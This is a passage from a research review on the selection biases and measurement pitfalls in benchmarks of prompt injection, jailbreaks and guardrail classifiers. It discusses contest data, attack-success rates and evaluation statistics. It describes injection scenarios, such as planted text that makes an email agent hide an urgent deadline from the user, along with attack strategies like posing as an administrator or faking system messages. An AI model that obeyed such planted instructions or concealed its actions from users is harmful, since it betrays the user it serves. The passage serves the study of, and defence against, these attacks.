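| Flagged | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 1,820 | 1,850 |
| Total | 120 | 1,880 | 2,000 |

Precision is 90/150, or 60%, and recall is 90/120, or 75%. The researchers read the 150 flagged prompts and discard the 60 that contain no authority claim, leaving a subset of 90 correct items.

The 30 claims that the search missed are subtler and contain none of the usual words. When a guardrail is then tested, it also has more trouble with these claims.

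| Authority claims | Number | Missed by the guardrail | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the subset | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Overlooked by the search | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| All | 120 | 24 | 20% |

The researchers see only the first row. They report a miss rate of 10%, which is half the true rate.

A confidence interval does not reveal the problem. For a rate p̂ observed in n items, the 95% Wilson interval, a common choice for proportions, runs between the two values of

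(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 9 misses in 90 items, this gives about 5% to 18%. The true rate of 20% lies outside it. The interval allows for the luck of drawing these 90 items and not another 90 of the same kind. It does not allow for the search having systematically left out a different kind.

More data would make the researchers more confident in the same wrong answer. With ten times as many prompts in the same proportions, the subset would have 900 items and the interval would narrow to about 8% to 12%.

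The size of the error follows from two things. Let R be the recall, m₁ the miss rate on the claims the search found, and m₂ the miss rate on those it overlooked. The true miss rate is

M = R·m₁ + (1 − R)·m₂

and the subset underestimates it by

M − m₁ = (1 − R)(m₂ − m₁)

In this example, the bias is 0.25 × 40 points, or 10 points. Precision does not appear in the formula because the researchers removed wrongly flagged items by hand. Checking the flagged items does not recover the overlooked claims. The bias disappears if recall is perfect or if the overlooked claims are no harder than the others.

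Items that a keyword search misses are likely to be harder for a simple guardrail, because both may depend on the same obvious wording. Buskila's tests of MedGemma are consistent with this, since advice attributed to a doctor had more effect than override commands that are easy to search for.

To estimate recall, the researchers have to read some of the prompts that the search did not flag. Suppose they read a random 200 of these 1,850 prompts and find three authority claims. That implies about 28 overlooked claims in total, close to the real 30. But because the estimate is based on only three claims, the interval for that total runs from about 9 to 80, so recall could be anywhere from 53% to 90%. Three claims are also far too few to measure how well the guardrail handles the claims that the search overlooks.

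Even a rough estimate of recall is useful, though. If the researchers knew that recall was 75% but knew nothing about the other 30 claims, they could report that the true miss rate was between 7.5% (9 in 120) and 32.5% (39 in 120), before allowing for sampling noise.

### Labels from a model and checks by people

A language model can find authority claims that contain none of the keywords, which should improve recall. The same calculation applies, because a labelling model also misses some items. If it comes from the same family as the guardrail, both may have trouble with the same prompts, and the subset would again leave out the hardest ones.

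Authority cues may also affect the labelling model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) includes a side experiment in which models rated the quality of answers from 1 to 10. When an answer cited a supposed book, quotation or web address, Qwen3-8B's average rating fell from 7.77 to between 5.46 and 6.30, while Llama 2's ratings changed by at most 0.10. Lower marks for a doubtful source may be reasonable, and rating answers is a different task from labelling prompts. Still, the same cue affected the two models very differently, so a subset could depend on which model did the labelling.

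People therefore need to check at least a sample of the labels, preferably before anyone runs the guardrail. Two people should label the same items independently. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items they labeled the same way, but it is misleading when the label is rare. In the invented benchmark, 6% of prompts contain an authority claim. Two people who each picked 6% of the prompts at random would agree about 89% of the time, because both would label nearly all the prompts "no".

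Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two random labellers would have a kappa of about zero, and perfect agreement gives 1.

Islam and colleagues report both measures for 200 outputs from ARBITER, a guardrail they trained to write out arguments for and against a prompt being safe before classifying it. Their two annotators agreed on 95.5% of the outputs (kappa 0.83) when judging whether each part served its purpose, and on 97.5% (kappa 0.92) when judging whether the reasoning led to the right conclusion. Agreement may be lower for authority claims, where the right label can depend on facts outside the prompt, as in the paired tests.

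### Dropping items

Some items fit the rule but cannot be used. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, tested a guardrail that compares each tool call with a list of approved actions. They took four user tasks and three attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four environments and combined them into 48 pairs. One of their tests needed an exact sequence of tool calls for every attack. AgentDojo has no such sequence for four of the pairs, so they excluded those before running anything and kept 44.

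This exclusion is sound because the reason for it is unrelated to the guardrail's performance and the paper gives the number of items excluded. The guardrail blocked all 44 attacks, but the exclusion narrows the question a little because the test included only attacks that consist of tool calls.

The four excluded pairs may have the same origin as ToolFence's 20 ambiguous cases. Those cases are all in Travel, which has 20 user tasks, so they probably come from pairing each task with one attacker goal that needs no tool call. Tong and colleagues used four user tasks per environment, so the same goal would give them four unusable pairs. If that is the origin, ToolFence kept the pairs from this goal as a separate group, while Tong and colleagues excluded them.

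Even if no attack succeeds in 44 attempts, one per item, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate extends up to 8%. Tong and colleagues add that success rates on the set don't measure how often attacks succeed in general, because they did not draw the items as a random sample of real attacks.

Changing the selection after seeing results is riskier. ToolFence also tested attacks that plant instructions in an agent's stored memory, using 400 cases from another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Fewer than 5% of the attacks succeeded, which made it hard to tell good defences from bad ones. The researchers therefore switched to a mixed set of 800 cases that also included injections in tool results. On that set, 40.2% of attacks succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-max. The switch makes sense for comparing defences, and the paper explains the reason for it. But the 40.2% is the success rate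 for the whole mix, so it would be wrong to quote it as the rate for memory attacks.

### Counting near-copies as separate items

The full version of AgentHarm has 440 tasks, made from four versions each of 110 distinct tasks. Each distinct task appears with and without some of its details, and with and without a hint about which tool to use first. If all four versions of a task always gave the same result, treating the 440 tasks as separate tests would make the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be. To avoid this, a researcher can keep one version of each task or calculate the interval from the 110 groups.

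In their study of jailbreaks, Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests. An earlier team had already removed duplicates from these 50.

Items can also be related in less obvious ways. In another ToolFence experiment, the guardrail wrongly allowed 5 of 285 unauthorised actions. All five came from one AgentDojo task, in which the user's own request gives the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. ToolFence treats values in the user's request as trusted, so it had no basis for rejecting the account number. The 1.8% failure rate comes from a single weakness that occurred five times, and with a different selection of tasks it could easily have been zero or much higher.

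### Adding controls

The choice of legitimate items affects the result as much as the choice of attacks.

Tong and colleagues paired each of their 44 attacks with a matching legitimate action. The guardrail allowed all 44 legitimate actions, so its false-alarm rate on them was zero. But DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 48 runs of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without the guardrail and only 20 of 48 with it.

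The list of approved actions explains much of the difference. It came from AgentDojo's reference solutions and included the exact arguments of every call. An agent often does the same work with slightly different arguments, and the guardrail then blocks it. Tong and colleagues examined 38 failures, across two models, that occurred only with the guardrail. In 33 of them, the agent had used an approved tool with arguments that did not match the list. Controls that follow the reference solution would never trigger these blocks, so it is better to take at least some controls from agents' own runs.

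BLINDSPOT pairs each attack with a "safe twin", a closely matched conversation in which the policy permits the action. These controls change the ranking of models.

| Model | Unsafe actions under attack | Safe twins completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 98% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 62% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks better than Llama-3.3-70B on attacks alone. Including the twins reveals that Claude failed about a quarter of the permitted tasks, while Llama failed almost none. An operator might reasonably prefer either model, depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

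AgentHarm also has a harmless version of every task, but most of these would make poor matched controls. In one pair, the harmful task is to order a forged passport, and the harmless one is to report a lost passport to a consulate. The website, the recipient and the request all differ, so if a guardrail blocks one task and allows the other, nobody can tell which difference mattered. The harmless versions do serve their intended purpose of checking that an agent can do this kind of work when it doesn't refuse.

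Researchers may also add their own attacks, and the size of an effect can then depend on how many they add. The experiment with 285 unauthorised actions compared four versions of ToolFence's permissions, each stricter than the last.

| Permission limited to | Unauthorised actions allowed |
| --- | --- |
| A particular tool | 254 of 285 (89.1%) |
| Also, approved sources for its arguments | 231 of 285 (81.1%) |
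| Also, the right stage of the task | 118 of 285 (41.4%) |
| Also, a fixed number of uses | 5 of 285 (1.8%) |

Li and colleagues added two kinds of violation to the set, using a permission at the wrong stage and using it too many times, which are exactly what the last two limits check. Each of these limits blocked another 113 actions, which makes them seem by far the most valuable. If all 226 of those actions were additions, though, only 59 unauthorised actions came from the agent itself, and the first two limits had already stopped 54 of them. The experiment shows that each limit works on the violation it was designed for, but not how much each would contribute against real attacks.

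### Why scores on different subsets cannot be compared

When Islam and colleagues tested ARBITER on WildJailbreak, they found only one other guardrail, AprielGuard, with published results on the full test set. They left out the rest because those guardrails had been tested only on subsets.

| Guardrail | Jailbreaks caught | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARBITER | 96.15% | 7.62% |
| AprielGuard | 96% | 31% |

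The two guardrails catch almost the same share of jailbreaks, but AprielGuard blocks about four times as many harmless prompts. They would have looked equally good on a subset containing only attacks. The guardrails tested on subsets could not be compared this way. A lower score could mean a weaker guardrail or a harder selection of prompts.

If every team published the identifiers of its items and the result on each one, others could compare two guardrails on the items both were tested on. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend reporting which requests a study used, how it selected them and how it combined the results. Even small differences in what an average includes can matter. In their study, the average attack success rate across eight jailbreak methods was 26.8% under one judge, but 24.7% when they included requests with no jailbreak.

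### The same items with a different judge

Results on identical items are still hard to compare if two teams define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small models on the same 50 requests and scored the responses in three ways. A keyword check counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier rated how risky the response was. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether the response was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

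| Attack method | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| A fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight methods under the keyword check and the least successful under Qwen3-30B. The researchers read one model's final responses and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but gave the attacker nothing useful.

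Persuasion is the method closest to authority claims, and its result depends just as heavily on the judge. It ranked first under Qwen3-30B and joint fifth under the classifier, so researchers could conclude that persuasion is a major threat or dismiss it, depending on which judge they used.

The table does not show which judge is right, because nobody had checked the judges against independent human labels for these responses. For some methods, the judges also selected among several responses in different ways. The keyword check is clearly a poor measure of useful help to an attacker, but the classifier and Qwen3-30B disagree in both directions, so neither is consistently stricter.

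### The same items with a different attacker

Attack success rates also depend on the threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker controls and can see. Tong and colleagues tested Qwen3 Max without protection under three threat models, using nearly the same AgentDojo pairs each time.

| What the attacker controls | Harmful outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| Text in a tool result | 7 of 144 runs (4.9%) |
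| A request telling the model to make the attacker's tool calls | 42 of 44 (95.5%) |
| The tool calls themselves, with no model involved | 44 of 44 (100%) |

Only the first row measures the model's resistance to tool injection. The other rows are for a model assumed to have more or less stopped resisting, which is the right assumption for testing whether a guardrail works without the model's help. Quoting 95.5% as Qwen3 Max's vulnerability to injection would overstate it by a factor of nearly 20, even though the items come from the same source.

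Results also depend on whether the attacker can see the agent's responses. In BLINDSPOT, letting the attacker adapt to each reply doubled the rate of unsafe actions for GPT-4o, from 11% to 22%, and raised it from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Longer conversations also raised GPT-4o's rate, from 5% when the attacker had a single turn to 22% over the full conversation.

The number and arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 tries per request, while the fictional story succeeded on 32% with one try. When both methods had at most five tries per request, the story succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. This change also cut the number of separate starting points for rewriting from five to one, so the number of tries may not explain the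 whole reversal.

If a prompt is fixed, readers can at least use its published identifier to find the exact text the model received. They can't do this for an adaptive attack, because two runs of the same BLINDSPOT combination can produce different conversations. To let others check its selection of authority claims from BLINDSPOT, a team would also have to publish the conversations.

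## Public attack contests and the test sets drawn from them

In a public attack contest, organisers build simulated agents and offer prizes to anyone who can break them. Participants can keep revising an attack until it works, so a contest can produce stronger and more varied attacks than a small research team would write. It also produces too many attempts to rerun on every new model, so the organisers select a smaller set as a benchmark. They usually select mainly by whether an attack succeeded, though they could use keywords or labels from a model.

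### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan AI ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for shares of a $40,000 prize pool. The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a graphical interface.

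Each scenario starts partway through a conversation, when the agent is about to read outside text that the participant partly controls. In one scenario, the user asks whether any emails are urgent. The planted text has to make the agent mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary.

Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than real attackers usually know. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off extra filters, so the results apply more to the models than to finished products.

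An attack had to cause the harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep the user from noticing. Two judges checked this:

- The tool judge is a program that compares the agent's actions with the target action.
- The prompt judge is a language model that reads the agent's visible response and scores it from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, always including concealment. Every score must exceed 7.

Thirty-two scenarios use both judges, seven use only the tool judge and two use only the prompt judge. Dziemian and colleagues chose the threshold of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this contest's data. Small changes to the threshold could matter, because their sample scoring guides describe 7–8 as a success, but a response that scored exactly 7 would fail under the stated rule.

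The concealment requirement lowered the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the prompt judge, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5%, and 23.7% of its harmful actions passed the prompt judge, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is therefore 17 times Claude's when concealment is required, but only about eight times Claude's when it isn't.

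The organisers reduced the data in four steps:

1. They counted each try at an attack as a chat. After they removed exact copies aimed at the same model in the same scenario, 271,588 chats remained.
2. Participants read the agent's response and decided whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634.
3. The judges passed 8,648.
4. The organisers sampled up to nine successes for each pairing of a model and a scenario, which gave a benchmark of 2,679 items.

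Overall, attacks succeeded in 3.2% of chats, or 12.8% of submissions. The published rates for individual models are per chat and range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. However, participants saw only anonymised model names, and most models drew 130 to 160 participants, so differences in how much attention each model received probably do not explain the ranking.

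### Why successful attacks alone cannot give a success rate

The benchmark keeps some of the successes and discards all the failures, so nobody can calculate the contest's success rate from it.

Suppose the participants had made another 271,588 attempts and all of them had failed. The overall rate would have halved:

8,648 / 271,588 = 3.2%

8,648 / 543,176 = 1.6%

The organisers would still have had the same 8,648 successes and could have drawn the same 2,679 items, so the benchmark is compatible with either rate, or with a much lower one.

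The limit of nine items per pairing also hides how often each model failed.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts in the contest | About 12,000 | About 19,600 |
| Success rate in the contest | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Successes, calculated from these | About 60 | About 1,670 |
| Items in the benchmark | 44 | 344 |
| Success rate on the whole benchmark | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini had about 28 times as many successful attacks against it as Claude, but it supplied only eight times as many items.

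For the last row, Dziemian and colleagues reran the benchmark on all 13 models and two others. The rates are much higher than in the contest because every item had already worked on at least one model. These rates are useful for comparing models on the same attacks, but they don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

The ratio between benchmark and contest rates varies by model, so dividing the benchmark rates by a fixed number would not recover the contest rates either. The benchmark rate is about five times the contest rate for the two models in the table. It is more than six times for Qwen3 VL 235B, which had a 53% benchmark rate and a contest rate below Gemini's 8.5%. Gemini was the most vulnerable model in the contest, but Qwen and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse on the benchmark.

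Including failed attacks in a benchmark preserves useful evidence about when an agent resists. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which describes another contest, reports 50 baseline trials in each of 21 scenarios. The attack success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and below 20% in nine, three of which had no successes. A benchmark built only from successful attacks would have no items from those three scenarios.

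### How the source models affect the scores

Selecting successful attacks also makes a benchmark harder for the models attacked in the contest, because those models have already failed on some of the items. Models that were not in the contest do not have this disadvantage.

Let wₛ be the share of items taken from attacks on source model s, and let tₛₘ be the share of those items that also work on model m. The success rate for model m on the benchmark is

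Tₘ = Σₛ wₛtₛₘ

The sum for model m includes attacks that originally succeeded against m itself. For example, 44 of the 2,679 items came from successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers reran each Claude model's own items on that model, at least half worked again, so these 44 probably account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against Opus. Excluding the 44 items would lower the attack success rate against Opus from 2.5% to about 1.7% or less.

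This bias is too small to explain every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, had an attack success rate of 16% on the benchmark, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own items had worked again, removing them would leave its rate at about 37%, so Gemini 3 Pro appears to be more resistant to these attacks.

The mix of sources can matter even more. Attacks that had broken robust models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare:

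- The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models.
- Attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Attacks from Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5.

Opus's attack success rate on a benchmark made only of the Sonnet items would therefore be at least four times its published rate. The full benchmark contains many more attacks collected against weak models, because those models failed more often. This mix makes robust models look safer than they would if tested only on the strongest attacks.

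Automated attackers can introduce a similar bias. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and warns against simple comparisons between models, partly because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models.

### How often attackers claimed authority

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to identify 27 strategies and label each attempt with the strategies it used, about four on average. Their "authority" category covers attacks presented as coming from an administrator, a developer, the user or another trusted party. A separate category covers fake system messages. The shares and the last column below are calculated from their counts.

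| Strategy | Share of attempts | Share of successes | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posing as an authority or the user | 41% | 44% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Imitating a system message | 30% | 34% | 3.6% | 3.0% |

An authority claim appeared in 44% of successful attacks and about 41% of failed ones. A test set containing only successful attacks could make such claims look very effective, but without failed attacks for comparison, it could not show whether they helped.

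The small differences in the last two columns do not isolate the effect of claiming authority, because most attacks combined several strategies and participants may have used more elaborate pretexts in harder scenarios.

The most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, had a success rate of only 4.3%, and the least successful, emotional appeals, had a rate of 1.6%. These rates are averages across many models and scenarios, so a strategy with a low average could still work very well against a particular model or in a particular scenario.

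### Why most of the attack text is private

Much of the attack text in these collections still works, so attackers could use it if it were published. Developers could also train their models on the published test set.

Gray Swan has published the scenarios and judging software, but not most of the attack text. It gives each participating lab the attacks on that lab's models and on open-weight models, and shares the full data with the British and American government institutes that test AI. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them.

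The public portion consists of 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but did not transfer to any closed model. This makes them safer to release but unsuitable for measuring the security of closed models. Every closed model in the experiment would look almost perfectly secure on this set because the organisers selected attacks that failed on those models.

Secrecy also makes it harder to build a subset of authority claims, because outside researchers can read the strategy counts but cannot check the labels on most items or add matched controls.

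Private sets still go out of date as models and attacks change, so Gray Swan plans to run new contests regularly. But human contests may not be enough. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human attackers may be approaching their limit, especially against Google's Gemini models. Their automated attacker could still reliably get models to follow instructions planted in tool results, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks such as Gray Swan's. The instructions asked for random harmless actions, so the models could not resist simply by recognising a harmful request.

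A more capable attacker with the same information could exceed the rates that Dziemian and colleagues report, so the rates are not a general upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound because participants knew so much about each scenario.

### How three other collections became benchmarks

Three earlier projects also reduced large collections to much smaller test sets. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) drew on an online game. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from another Gray Swan contest. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) drew the b³ benchmark from a game run by the security company Lakera.

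| Benchmark | Collection | Items kept | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor Trust | 126,808 attacks | 775 hijacking, 569 extraction | Worked on at least two of three reference models |
| ART | About 1.8 million attempts, with 62,000 successes | 4,700 | Passed a stricter judge, with up to five per model and scenario |
| b³ | 194,331 distinct attacks, with 10,935 successes | 210 | Highest average score across seven models |

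In Tensor Trust, players wrote instructions telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to grant access only to someone with a secret code. Other players tried to get in without the code (hijacking) or to make the model reveal it (extraction). To build the hijacking set, Toyer and colleagues found 1,586 promising attacks and 3,839 usable defences, paired them at random, and kept the pairs in which the attack succeeded against at least two of three reference models. They then removed unsuitable pairs by hand.

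This selection lowered the reference models' scores for resisting attacks, because the researchers had kept attacks that fooled those models. It also raised their scores for accepting the correct code, because the researchers had kept only defences that worked properly on at least two of the models.

ART draws on attacks against 22 models in 44 scenarios. It includes up to five attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, so it could have had at most 4,840 items, and it has 4,700. Nearly every pairing reached the limit, so readers can infer almost nothing about how often a model failed from its number of items. Zou and colleagues found that attacks generally worked best on the models they were written for.

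The contest's success rate again depends heavily on how an attempt is defined. About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, but the paper's overall rate is 12.7%, at least partly because it is calculated per user session. Unlike the later Arena, this contest included direct attacks typed by the user, which succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks. Imitations of system messages were among the most common successful strategies, and variants worked on every model and in every scenario.

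For b³, Bazinska and colleagues reran every successful attack on all seven models from their contest and averaged the scores. They kept the best seven attacks for each of ten scenarios at three levels of defence. Averaging across models makes an attack less likely to qualify because of one model's peculiar weakness. It also excludes attacks that are very effective against one model but ineffective against the others.

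They withheld these 210 attacks and released a weaker set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the withheld attacks had a mean score of 0.56 and the public ones 0.18. A team that used only the public data could therefore greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability to the best attacks. Part of the gap may come from selection, though, because an attack can reach the top seven through a few lucky runs and then average lower in new ones.

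Bazinska and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed fairly stable when they changed the selection rule, and that attack quality affected it most. A selected set can therefore rank models reasonably well even if its scores are a poor measure of how often attacks succeed.

### Reworded copies

The Arena's organisers removed duplicates with MD5, a function that turns a text into a short fingerprint. Identical texts have the same fingerprint, so this method finds exact copies quickly. It misses near-copies because changing a single comma normally produces a completely different fingerprint.

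Another approach measures how many words two texts share. If A and B are their sets of distinct words, the overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Compare three versions of a harmless request:

| Text | Same fingerprint as the first? | Word overlap with the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Please add lunch to the calendar at noon | – | – |
| Please add lunch to the calendar at one | No | 7/9 (78%) |
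| Put a midday meal in my diary | No | 0/15 (0%) |

Exact matching treats these as three different texts. Word overlap catches the second but misses the third, which makes much the same request as the first in different words. Toyer and colleagues used minhash, a fast way to estimate overlap, to remove near-copies of defences.

Dziemian and colleagues looked for similar attacks by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One group contained 63 nearly identical successful attacks from one participant, which together had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers left such groups in the data because they were unsure how best to remove repeated strategies.

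If all 63 are in the benchmark, they make up 2.4% of it. Fixing the single weakness they exploit could then lower the attack success rate against a model by up to 2.4 percentage points. Removing all but one would discard the evidence that the same template works in many settings. Reporting results by group as well as by item would preserve that evidence.

### When a larger collection gives a weaker defence

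Repeated attacks in a collection can also cause problems when developers use it for training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. The news site Help Net Security covered the study on 20 November 2026 in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026).

He and colleagues used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when an attack works. The researchers ran both on 560 AgentDyn cases, saved the successful attacks and trained the target model to resist them. They then tested the retrained model with three unseen attack methods on 40 AgentDojo cases.

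The researchers did this with two small models and two training methods. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker, while the other method taught it to imitate recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table also includes PIPETTE, the researchers' own attacker. The percentages in the table are the highest success rates among the three unseen methods, so lower is better.

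| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks collected against Qwen3-4B | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacks collected against Llama-3.1-8B | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

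PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer from both models, but in three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than "three of four" suggests. In the first comparison, attackers hijacked the agent in 19 of 40 cases after training on PISmith's attacks and in 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. In each of the other three, the difference was only one or two cases. The two Llama collections are also nearly the same size, so comparing them tells us little about the effect of collecting more attacks.

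PIPETTE collected the most attacks and produced the best defence in every comparison, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. He et al. think variety explains the difference. An attacker rewarded for each success can find one trick, such as pretending that the user's task is finished, and reuse it across many cases. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on the text. RL-Hammer's developers report that their attacker satisfied its measure by changing capitalisation and wording or by adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) observes that most automated injection attackers optimise for success and efficiency but not explicitly for variety.

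To compare techniques instead of wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked. They reduced the descriptions to 32 basic techniques, and another model scored how well these explained a set of unseen attacks. A score of 1 means the collection already covers the techniques in those attacks.

For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith kept finding successful attacks, but its score stopped improving, or fell, after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for successful attacks that the known techniques do not explain, and its score reached about 0.60.

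This supports the idea that the first two attackers kept finding variations on a few tricks. But nobody has checked the judging model against human labels, and He and colleagues do not establish that low variety alone caused the weaker defences, because the collections also differ in size and in how the attackers sampled cases. Training the same model on sets that differ only in the number of techniques would be a cleaner test.

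He et al. chose 40 test cases in which simple attacks had already broken an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so that they could focus their limited number of resource-intensive attacks on known weak points. They describe the results as a stress test and warn against reading them as success rates for AgentDojo as a whole.

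## Guardrails tested and trained on selected items

Developers train a guardrail classifier on examples of attacks and ordinary text, mostly from public benchmarks, and often test it on similar examples. The choice of examples therefore affects both what the guardrail learns and how well it appears to work. The same is true when developers train a language model to resist attacks without a separate guardrail.

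### What two of Meta's classifiers detect

Researchers often use two of Meta's classifiers as baselines: Prompt Guard 2, which screens for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and Llama Guard 3, which screens for harmful content. Promptfoo's *LLM Guardrail Benchmark Lies*, an entry in an online catalogue of weaknesses in AI systems, puts their detection rates for indirect injections and attacks on agents as low as 7–37%. The figures come from tests in Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), but the 7% is not the rate for either Meta classifier.

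| Guardrail | Indirect injections detected | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether a prompt is safe | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Fomin's own classifier | 66.7% | 6.8% |

The 7.1% is the result for an ordinary language model acting as a judge, and it depends heavily on the instructions the model is given. In a smaller test with four versions of those instructions, the same model detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. When told to act as a security analyst, it detected 93% but also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

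Fomin left Meta's classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, out of the test on InjecAgent, the benchmark with prewritten tool responses, because of their input formats, so neither has a score for attacks on agents. Llama Guard 3 accepts only alternating user and assistant messages, which rules out conversations that contain a tool message. Prompt Guard 2 takes plain text as input and has no field for the definitions of an agent's tools.

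A missing score doesn't mean that a classifier detects no injections. A developer can still copy a tool's output into either classifier as ordinary text, but the classifier then can't reliably tell which part came from a tool. Fomin did something similar for two other classifiers by writing each conversation as text with the roles marked. One, from ProtectAI, detected 8.0% of the injections with a false alarm rate of 4.2%. The other, from Deepset, detected over 99.9% but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, too many for it to be useful in practice.

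Fomin's own simple classifier reads the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. It looks much better than Prompt Guard 2 in the table, but it raises 17 times as many false alarms. The classifier scores each prompt and flags those above a threshold, so raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. With the threshold set to match Llama Guard 3's 3.0% false alarm rate, it detected 60.4% of indirect injections, more than twice as many as Llama Guard 3. At Prompt Guard 2's false alarm rate of 0.4%, it detected only 20.5%, compared with 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2. An operator who screens millions of harmless messages might reasonably prefer Prompt Guard 2.

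### Why a new dataset is harder than new items

Developers usually hold back a random share of their items from training and test the classifier on them. The classifier has still seen other items from the same datasets, and a dataset often has a recognisable format. If all the attacks in a collection begin with a subject line and all the harmless prompts are questions, a classifier could score perfectly by looking for subject lines. A random test would not reveal the problem because the test items have the same formats.

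Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this shortcut. The researcher trains the classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

Fomin compared the two kinds of test on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the resulting 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could take a shortcut and label those prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier trained to name a prompt's source was correct 96.6% of the time.

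The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It was 0.996 with random test items and 0.912 with whole datasets left out, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from about 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of this rise may come from combining the results, because a different classifier scored each left-out dataset and the classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale.

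Accuracy fell by very different amounts on different datasets. The two columns below use somewhat different samples from each one.

| Dataset | Accuracy on new items from a familiar dataset | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
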